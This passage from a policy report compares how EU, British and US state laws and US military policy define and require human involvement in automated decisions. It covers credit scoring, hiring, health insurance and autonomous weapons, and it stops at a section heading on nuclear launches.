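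Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

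These are nearly the same qualities that a reviewer needs under the 2018 guidelines on Article 22. But the AI Act does not require the bank's overseer to read each application. Three trained employees might monitor refusal rates, check a sample of files and switch the software off if something looks wrong. Depending on the risk, that could satisfy Article 14 even though no person would look at most applicants' cases. Article 22 still governs whether the bank may issue the refusals without a person.

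The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as when cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But this requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove the check where a mistaken match would do the most harm.

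Article 6(3) exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. It can also qualify if it looks for patterns in past decisions and is not meant to "replace or influence the previously completed human assessment" without proper human review. A program that checks an examiner's finished marks for inconsistencies might be exempt on this ground.

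The Act's exemption for preparatory tasks resembles SCHUFA's defence that it only informed the banks. Credit agencies cannot use the exemption by describing their scores as preparation, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a credit score is a profile. The risk that providers will avoid the high-risk rules is greater for systems that do no profiling. Providers first assess for themselves whether a system is exempt. They must document the assessment, but an authority might not examine it until something has gone wrong.

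The Act also gives people a right to an explanation whether or not the decision was solely automated. Article 86 covers most of the listed high-risk systems. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the organisation what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This would help a loan applicant who might get no explanation under the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR because a clerk had some real influence on the decision.

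The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate part of the Commission's package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026). The Council adopted the law on 29 June and it entered into force on 27 July, days before the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

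The delay temporarily weakens the requirement for human oversight. The AI Act as enacted in 2024 would have required a bank using a new scoring system in early 2027 to have trained people oversee it, but the amended Act does not require this until December of that year. The effect may last longer for some systems, because the Act generally exempts those already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. In the meantime, Article 22 remains the main EU rule that can require the bank to involve a person in an individual refusal.

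## New limits on automated decisions in Britain and US states, 2023 to 2026

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, so Parliament could rewrite the British version of Article 22 on its own. While EU governments were still arguing about the article, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. In the same years, California and Colorado were writing their first broad rules on automated decisions. Lawmakers in all three places had to decide how much a person must do before a decision stops counting as automated.

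### What counts as human involvement in Britain

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The old article did not define "solely", so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data protection regulator, defined it in guidance. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* treated a process as solely automated if it excluded any human influence on the outcome. The rule did not cover decisions where someone "weighs up and interprets" the computer's result before applying it.

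The statute now roughly matches the regulator's earlier advice. In the loan case, a bank can no longer argue that a clerk's signature alone takes a refusal outside the rule. The new definition at least clarifies the law on this point, and makes it stricter if a British court would otherwise have accepted the signature.

The Act does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but anyone judging it must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A bank will therefore find it harder to call a clerk's part meaningful if the clerk sees little besides a credit score. The EU Court's SCHUFA judgment supports a similar conclusion. British courts may consider that judgment but need not follow it.

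### From a ban to a right of challenge

The larger change is to when solely automated decisions are allowed. The old article allowed them only under its exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, the new articles remove these conditions, except for decisions that use special category data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. The ICO described the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026).

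The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give people information about solely automated decisions taken about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The organisation still needs a legal basis for using the data. Article 22B rules out one basis, a new list of pre-approved public-interest purposes called "recognised legitimate interests".

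The ban still applies to significant decisions based even partly on special category data, with two exceptions. Software alone may take such a decision if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind it. It may also do so if the use serves a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

| The loan case | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
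|---|---|---|
| Software refuses and nobody looks at the file | Lawful only under one of the three exceptions | Lawful with safeguards |
| A clerk merely confirms the refusal | The same, according to the ICO's guidance | The same as a refusal by software, by statute |
| A clerk studies the file and could approve the loan | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |
| The software uses the applicant's health records | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
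| The applicant asks for a person after an automated refusal | The bank must provide one | The bank must provide one |

By the fixed-case test, this clearly weakens the requirement for an applicant whose file contains no special category data. Even a small bank whose clerk has time to review every file can now leave every refusal to software without showing that it needs to. Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules are not retroactive, so someone refused in January 2026 can still rely on the old ones.

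The bank that needed about 42 clerks to read 1,000 refusals a day could manage with two or three if only 50 of the refused applicants asked for a review each day.

Applicants also need to know that a decision was automated before they can challenge it as such, and a rejected applicant who isn't told personally might reasonably assume that a person had read the file. Under the explanatory notes, organisations can choose between personalised notifications and general notices, provided that the information is clear, easy to find and helps people use their rights. The legal charity Public Law Project warned in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that decision-makers might publish generic information in an obscure online privacy notice. It wanted the Act to require a personal notice at the time of the decision, explaining how and why the organisation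 had reached it.

### Sensitive data as the dividing line

The government kept the ban for special category data partly to reduce the risk of discrimination. Public Law Project objected that other data can act as a proxy for it. A postcode, for example, may reveal much about someone's ethnic origin. The charity cited the algorithm that lowered the A-level results of disadvantaged pupils in England in 2020, and the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI, which used data such as water bills. It said both did serious harm without using special category data.

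The objection is partly right, because the sensitivity of the data is a poor guide to how much a decision matters. A refused loan does the same damage whatever data the bank used. Discrimination law still applies to the bank, but it does not require a person to read the application. However, the old article did not prevent discrimination through proxies either, because a bank could comply by relying on an exception or by using a clerk who overlooked the same problems as the software.

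### Why the government wanted the change

Baroness Jones, the minister who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, argued that organisations did not know when they could automate a decision or which safeguards applied. Privacy Laws & Business' *House of Lords debates the UK's new Data Bill* (2024) quotes her complaint that this led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement". The bill would set out people's rights more clearly and provide that human involvement "must be meaningful or else it does not count".

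This is a fair account of the old incentive, since a bank could hope to escape the ban by adding a nominal reviewer. The reform weakens that incentive because adding a nominal reviewer no longer stops a decision from counting as automated, and full automation is now lawful in most cases. But a government that only wanted to stop token reviews could have adopted the new definition and kept the ban. Public Law Project made this point when it complained that ministers presented the bill as a clarification. The Act now treats a rubber-stamped decision as automated but permits it if no special category data is involved.

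Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried to remove the whole clause. In the debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, he argued that the bill makes individuals enforce their rights, whereas companies previously had to show why automation was permissible. He also wanted the safeguards to cover "predominantly" automated decisions. The campaigners Open Rights Group had asked for something similar, and in *Data Use and Access Bill*, delli Santi (2024) recommended extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions.

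Lord Vallance replied for the government that a predominantly automated decision already has meaningful human involvement, and that adding the category would make it uncertain when the safeguards applied. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, also preferred a binary test, though he accepted that it depended heavily on the word "meaningful". This is a problem because if a careful clerk bases 90 per cent of a decision on a score, the decision falls entirely outside Article 22C, and the applicant loses the article's right to information and to a second look.

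### The minister's power to define "meaningful"

Article 22D lets the secretary of state specify by regulation that there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. A minister could rule that a clerk with ten seconds per file is never meaningfully involved, or that a clerk who checks a sample of refusals is meaningfully involved in every refusal. Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations but normally cannot amend them.

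A minister can widen or narrow the definition that triggers the safeguards, but can only tighten the safeguards themselves. Regulations may add measures, set further requirements such as deadlines, or specify what does not satisfy Article 22C, but they may not amend the article.

Peers had raised the same problem with the previous Conservative government's bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024), a speaker objected that a minister could deem a decision to have had meaningful human involvement "even if there was no active review by a human decision-maker". Baroness Jones, then in opposition, had proposed that the bill require reviewers to have at least the necessary competence, training, authority to alter the decision and analytical understanding of the data. Public Law Project asked the Labour government to put Jones's wording into the new Act.

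The government refused similar amendments in January 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Report (1st Day) (Continued)* (2025), Lord Vallance argued that when human involvement becomes meaningful depends on context, and that the ICO's guidance already required an active reviewer with discretion to change the decision. Viscount Colville worried that a definition written by ministers might be watered down into a "tick-box exercise".

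Differences in context justify leaving some of the detail open, but they do not explain why Parliament could not set a minimum. It is hard to think of a context in which a reviewer who cannot change a decision is meaningfully involved in it. Guidance protects people less than a statutory minimum would, because a minister's regulations would override it.

### Police and intelligence services

The Act has separate rules for the police. Under these rules, only decisions with adverse effects count as significant, and the police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. They must do so without being asked, even if the suspect never learns about the automated decision. Regulations can change the Act's definition of meaningful involvement.

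The test for human involvement is much looser for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if nobody had a chance to accept, reject or influence it at any stage. If an analyst could have stopped a decision but never looked at it, the decision seems not to count as entirely automated, whereas the rules for banks and employers would treat it as solely automated.

### How the regulator reads the new law

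The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, reviewers should be trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing a system does not count as involvement in its decisions, because the design work ends before any real case arises. The provisions do not cover systems that only apply a rule that a person has set, such as a rule to decline a type of payment card.

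The ICO tested this approach on recruitment after talking to more than 30 employers. Most believed that their software only supported human decisions, but *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's resulting report, concludes that in practice they were using it to make solely automated decisions.

In one case study, software labels job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager has every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button and has both access to the answers and formal authority to decide. The green candidates may get a human decision in the same process.

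The ICO lets employers choose between giving every candidate a proper review and applying the safeguards to automated rejections. Under the old law, automated rejections also required an exception.

These findings cast doubt on official figures for how much automation the rules affect. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 1 per cent of businesses handling digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large firms, reported automated decision-making in 2024. It infers that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But if employers routinely mistake automated decisions for human ones, a survey that relies on their own descriptions will miss many cases. The assessment also cites a survey in which 91 per cent of British adults had concerns about computers taking important decisions without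 human input.

The regulator's guidance on automated decisions was not yet final by late autumn 2026. The ICO's *Technology*, a list of planned publications, gave the date as winter 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still called the guidance "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice is to follow. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator also asked developers how they apply the rules to AI agents, which can book, buy or share data on someone's behalf. An agent may take many small steps before anyone sees a result, which makes it harder to decide which steps a person should review.

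### California's shrinking definition

California's privacy agency, which had no general ban to relax, set out to give consumers new rights when businesses use "automated decisionmaking technology". The scope of those rights depended on how the agency defined the technology, and it narrowed the definition with each major draft.

The first draft, in late 2023, covered software that made a decision or facilitated a human one. The formal proposal of November 2024 required the software to "substantially facilitate" the human decision, meaning that the person used its output as a key factor. In May 2025 the agency removed facilitation from the draft rules. The final rules, which the state approved that September, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

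A hiring manager might read each application but give the most weight to a software score. The 2024 draft would have covered the score because it was a key factor in the decision. The final rules do not cover it if the manager is involved in the way they require.

A tool stays outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses that output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A manager who clicks through the red candidates would not meet this test. This test is more precise than the British Act and contains much of the minimum standard that the British government declined to enact.

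A business that uses a covered tool for a significant decision must generally tell people beforehand, explain the tool's logic on request and let them opt out. For many decisions, it does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the result. Businesses already using such tools have until January 2027 to comply.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had campaigned against the broader drafts as too expensive. Some state legislators objected that the agency was exceeding its powers, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to narrow the rules. Alastair Mactaggart, an agency board member who had led the campaign for the state's privacy law, also said the drafts were too broad. Privacy and labour groups wanted to keep the wider definition.

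The agency first estimated that the whole package, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in its first year. The 2025 revisions cut that estimate by well over half. Part of the saving came from dropping businesses' duties to people whom software still assesses, so those people get less protection than the agency first proposed.

The drafts were never binding, so narrowing them did not, strictly speaking, weaken a legal requirement. Californians gained new rights, but far fewer than the agency first proposed. The largest cuts were to proposed rights covering cases where software influences a person who still makes the final decision.

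### Colorado's right of appeal

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, used the broader kind of test that California abandoned. It covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A factor could be substantial if it assisted the decision and could change the outcome, so adding a human reviewer would not by itself have exempted a system.

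The act did not require a person to make the first decision. Anyone who received an adverse decision was to be told the reasons and given a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. The appeal had to allow human review if that was technically feasible, unless the delay would harm the person, for instance by endangering their life. A company could have argued that human review was not feasible, but this would rarely have been true of a loan application, which an employee could read.

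A bank also counted as fully compliant if its regulators examined it under rules on high-risk AI that were at least as strict and required it to audit its systems for discrimination. Nothing expressly required those rules to include an appeal to a person, so a loan applicant might have had a weaker right of appeal than a job applicant.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Technology companies and other businesses objected to its cost and breadth. Legislators failed to agree on a revision, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. The delay removed five months of planned protection and gave opponents another legislative session to seek changes to the 2024 terms, including the appeal.

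### A firm rule for health insurers

In September 2024 California adopted a much firmer rule for health insurers, which often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

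The rule applies whether or not a decision is "solely" automated, and however much weight the software carries. An insurer cannot offer an appeal as a substitute for the clinician, and the rule has no exception for consent or for a large volume of claims. Software may still sort requests and help clinicians assess them, but it may not base its conclusions only on data about groups of patients.

California legislators were able to protect human decisions in health insurance from software partly because state law already reserved denials based on medical necessity to qualified clinicians. Insurers already employed these clinicians, which kept the additional cost down. Licensing also gave legislators a ready test of competence. Clerks who read loan applications and managers who screen job candidates have no comparable licence.

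The decision is also easy to define, and the law is strict only about outcomes that go against the patient, so an insurer can still approve treatment quickly. The California Medical Association, which represents the state's physicians, sponsored the bill. Its members had a professional interest in keeping these decisions with clinicians. Few rejected borrowers or job applicants have the support of such an organised group.

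By the fixed-case test, Senate Bill 1120 made the law somewhat stricter. Before it, an insurer that let software determine a denial and had a doctor sign it might have argued that the doctor had made the decision. The law now specifies what the doctor must consider and expressly bars the software from deciding. It sets no minimum time for the doctor's review, so the rapid sign-offs that insurers' critics had complained about remain possible.

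## US weapons policy and the Geneva talks, 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024, the American standard for autonomous weapons was still "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Defense Department had set this standard in Directive 3000.09 and could change it on its own. Over the next three years, the White House, Congress and a private AI company tried to influence how much the standard would allow. Meanwhile, diplomats in Geneva were working on a text that combined "judgment" with "control", the word American officials had resisted.

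### Nuclear decisions in 2024

The firmest new rules of 2024 concerned nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration issued NSM-25, its *National Security Memorandum on AI*, on how defence and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Its companion, *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), listed prohibited uses of AI, including removing a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because the ban included "informing", it applied to the officers who assess a missile warning as well as to those who carry out a launch order.

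A month later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only the decision itself, and neither country accepted an obligation that the other could verify.

In December 2024 Congress stated in the annual defence act that, as a matter of policy, the use of AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A statement in an act is harder to undo than a White House framework, but this one did not prohibit any particular use of AI. The principle also concerned carrying out a decision, not the warnings and analysis that lead to it.

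### The strategy memorandum of January 2026

In a strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of the memorandum's seven priority projects would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

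Some of the memorandum's orders could reduce the human role, although it does not mention human judgment or Directive 3000.09. Hegseth gave the acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. AI companies' policies normally rule out certain uses of their models. Under the new language, a company could object only to a use that was illegal.

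According to a CNN report carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. The more specific limits are in Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the department could change without asking its suppliers. If the department broke the directive without breaking the law, a supplier bound by an "any lawful use" contract would have little basis for objecting.

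The memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", run by the research chief, with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" that slow testing and fielding. Senior review of autonomous weapons is a non-statutory requirement. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive it, and only in urgent cases, but Hegseth outranks the deputy secretary, and his memorandum makes no exception for weapons reviews. No public evidence shows that the board has waived one. A drone that selects enemy fighters by itself therefore still needed senior approval after January 2026, though the department now had a second possible way to waive the review.

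Hegseth's reason for hurrying was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means that AI systems may not behave quite as their users intend. That view is defensible for a logistics program but harder to defend for a weapon that chooses targets, because its mistakes could harm civilians. The memorandum does not distinguish between the two, so the officials who judge what level of human involvement is "appropriate" have to do so themselves, under orders to go faster.

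### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Hegseth called the company's chief executive an "ideological lunatic", according to KTVZ.

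This report counts only laws, treaties and official policies as human-decision requirements, so the department did not weaken an existing requirement by rejecting Anthropic's contract condition. But for some weapons, the condition would have been stricter than the directive. For example, the directive allows a contractor to build Claude into a drone that searches an area and attacks people without a supervisor, provided senior officials approve it twice, whereas Anthropic would not have allowed it.

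Whether the condition covers missile defence depends on whether it is read as banning all autonomous weapons or only "fully" autonomous ones. A battery that fires automatically while its crew watches is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, so a ban on all such weapons would include it. The narrower ban probably would not, because the crew can stop the firing. A company that wanted to write either limit into a contract would have had to settle the same definitions that states had been arguing about in Geneva since 2014.

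The case for the department's position is partly democratic, because elected officials appoint the people who set weapons policy and Congress can question them, while voters have no say in a company's terms of use. Commanders also need to know that a supplier will not withdraw a system during an operation. The case for the supplier is that it knows where its model is unreliable and is normally free to decline work it considers unsafe. Its refusal may also be the only precise limit on a weapon when the official standard is as vague as "appropriate".

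The courts have not decided which of these arguments is better. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

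Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, not how much human judgment a weapon needs. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the department will not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. It could buy another company's model and continue to set the human role through its own directive.

### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 drew attention to AI that helps forces choose targets, which Directive 3000.09 hardly covers. In the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it was a girls' school that the military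 had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because its data was outdated.

Nobody outside the government can yet tell what part AI played in the strike. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir denies that there is evidence of a fault in its software (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

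The public record does not show whether software proposed the school as a target, or what the officer who approved the strike could see. An officer working without AI might have made the same mistake if the only available data was old. But press reports suggest that someone had raised a warning, and if so, a person with time to read it could have stopped the attack.

Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in the war. That may be formally correct, which is also why the directive has so little effect here. If an officer selects a building from a list and a missile strikes it, no autonomous weapon has selected a target, even if software wrote the list. The directive therefore does not require senior review, however briefly the officer looked at the entry.

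CSIS proposes closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring some targeting software under the directive's rules on testing and review. It would be difficult to decide which software to count, since almost any intelligence database can contribute to a strike.

### The order to rewrite the directive

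In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Donald Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The update had to account for the rapid evolution of AI, ensure the adoption of systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and fit the memorandum's general policy of speeding up the use of AI.

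None of this requires a particular amount of human judgment. The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of individuals through whom authority, direction and control pass. Using a drone could be consistent with that definition if an authorised commander sent it out, even if nobody approved its targets afterwards. The memorandum also requires "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor an AI system and take corrective action, which fits a human on the loop better than one in the loop. It accuses America's competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but does not define such oversight for American forces.

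It also does not order Hegseth to reduce the human role. It makes commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties, and it calls for AI systems to be reliable and tested. The department could have complied by updating the directive's language on AI without changing the duties the directive imposes.

The memorandum is much more definite about suppliers. No company may have the ability to disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, with exceptions lasting at most a year. An operator can still switch a weapon off under these terms, but a supplier that wanted a human to approve each attack would have no technical means of enforcing that condition.

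The memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework that prohibited agencies from removing a human from critical nuclear actions was guidance issued under NSM-25, so that prohibition appears to have lapsed.

The effect is clearest at the warning stage, where an agency might want AI to assess a possible missile launch and send its conclusion to the president without an officer checking it. The 2024 framework prohibited this if the check was critical to informing the president's decision. The 2024 defence act probably does not prohibit it, because the principle it protects concerns carrying out the decision. By the fixed-case test this looks like a softening, unless other rules fill the gap. The 2022 nuclear policy, which contained similar words, might do so if the present administration still follows it. A new governance policy for national security AI and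 a classified annex were due within 90 days, and either might contain a similar ban.

EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objected to the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accusing the administration of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. "Removing guardrails" fairly describes what happened to the 2024 guidance, but it is premature for autonomous weapons because the 2023 directive stayed in force until the department replaced it.

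### An update without a public text

The deadline was 3 September, but the department appears not to have published an updated directive by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without clearing it for release. If it did issue one, Hegseth would have had to notify the defence committees within 30 days, but the committees do not have to publish the notice. The 2023 directive remains the public rule until a new text appears.

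The department expanded its use of autonomous systems without waiting for the new text. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Democrats in Congress worried about the update while the department was still preparing it. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He told NOTUS that taking humans out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill people and therefore easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He trusted the military to want reliable weapons and said the existing text was adaptable to new technology.

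A reliable weapon can still leave very little for a person to decide. Horowitz is probably right that commanders do not want weapons that behave unpredictably, but a drone that correctly identified enemy fighters 99 times out of 100 might be reliable enough for them even if no one looked at a target before it fired.

Competition is another argument for a flexible text. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some defence leaders believe the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy might be outdated within six months and had to take account of what adversaries would bring to battle. If he is right, a yearly review of the directive makes sense. But it also gives the department a chance each year to lower the requirement, which campaigners and Congress would have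 to watch for.

### "Always in the loop"

In June 2026 a Defense Department official, trying to reassure critics, told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. The official added that the military keeps a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions".

The first statement misdescribes the Department of Defense directive, which does not always require a human in the loop. The 2023 text does not use the phrase "in the loop", and it sets up the senior review for weapons whose operators do not approve each target.

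It is also inaccurate as history, at least in the usual sense of "in the loop", because the crews of automatic defences such as Phalanx had long been "on the loop".

The official may have meant something looser, for example that a person always decides to deploy a weapon and remains responsible for it. The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, which supports this reading. In this sense, the statement is true of nearly every weapon, including a drone that hunts for people after a commander launches it. The second statement, about "critical operational decisions", depends on which decisions the department considers critical.

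An official's remark to a reporter does not change a directive, but it could mislead legislators. A senator who believed the directive already required a human in the loop would see little reason to pass a law on the subject, and might not object if an update removed protections that seemed redundant.

Some evidence suggests that other military texts were moving the opposite way. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, writes that the Pentagon changed its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 to include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The source is a software company's blog, not an official publication, and the quoted passage may describe future systems without authorising them. If the quotation is accurate, though, military planners were describing humans on the loop two months before the official's statement.

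### The Senate's draft law

On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association, its provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the basic text. They also draw on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026).

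The committee supports autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. It would nevertheless write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. Weapons would have to be designed and used so that commanders and operators could exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft doesn't define either phrase, but it attaches specific duties to them:

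| Point | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment | The same, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping a weapon | Operator must be able to intervene in supervised systems; AI must allow people to deactivate it if it misbehaves | Supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control |
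| Senior review | Required, with exemptions and an urgent-need waiver | Review process written into law |
| AI that plans attacks | No specific rule | Not without appropriate human judgment |
| Nuclear launch | No specific rule | AI may not make the decision |
| Who can change the text | The department | Congress |

The draft would be stricter than the directive on drones that attack people without a supervisor. The directive lets senior officials approve such a drone if they are satisfied that people exercised enough judgment beforehand. The draft would also require the drone's design to allow supervision and include some way to end an attack.

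How strict this would be in practice depends on what counts as a way to terminate an attack. An enemy who jams radio signals can cut the link between a drone and its operator. If the law required a working link, the military could not use these drones where signals are jammed, which is where it most wants them. A timer that shuts the drone down after 20 minutes might also count, but the drone could still attack several people in that time. The department would presumably prefer that a timer be enough, and the words "intervention or termination" could be read that way.

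The draft would change little for the missile-defence battery, because its crew can already watch and stop the firing. The main change would be in record-keeping. The draft requires systems to store the data and logic behind each target selection, which would help investigators after a mistake. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The rule on planning attacks would cover the kind of software used in the Iran war. According to NOTUS, the draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not explain what that judgment would look like. An officer who approves a list of targets after a short look might satisfy the rule. The department would still have to say how officers exercise judgment over targeting software, which the directive does not require.

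The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A cut that large could leave too few staff to do the testing the draft requires.

Putting the review process into statute would also stop the Barrier Removal Board from waiving it, because the Board can waive only non-statutory requirements. Horowitz was not very concerned about the update, but he thought Congress could make a real difference by writing the human role in decisions on the use of force into law.

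According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, a separate provision requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever the deputy secretary waives senior review in an urgent case. The notice must describe the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and how long it should last, and may have a classified annex. The provision does not narrow the waiver power, but makes it harder to use without Congress finding out.

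The committee's draft was not law in early December. The committee had approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. But on 14 July a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill, which normally needs 60 votes, failed by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026).

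By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The House bill separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. The two chambers appear not to have published an agreed text, so the Senate's provisions could still change or be dropped in negotiations.

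### Nuclear launches and the talks with China

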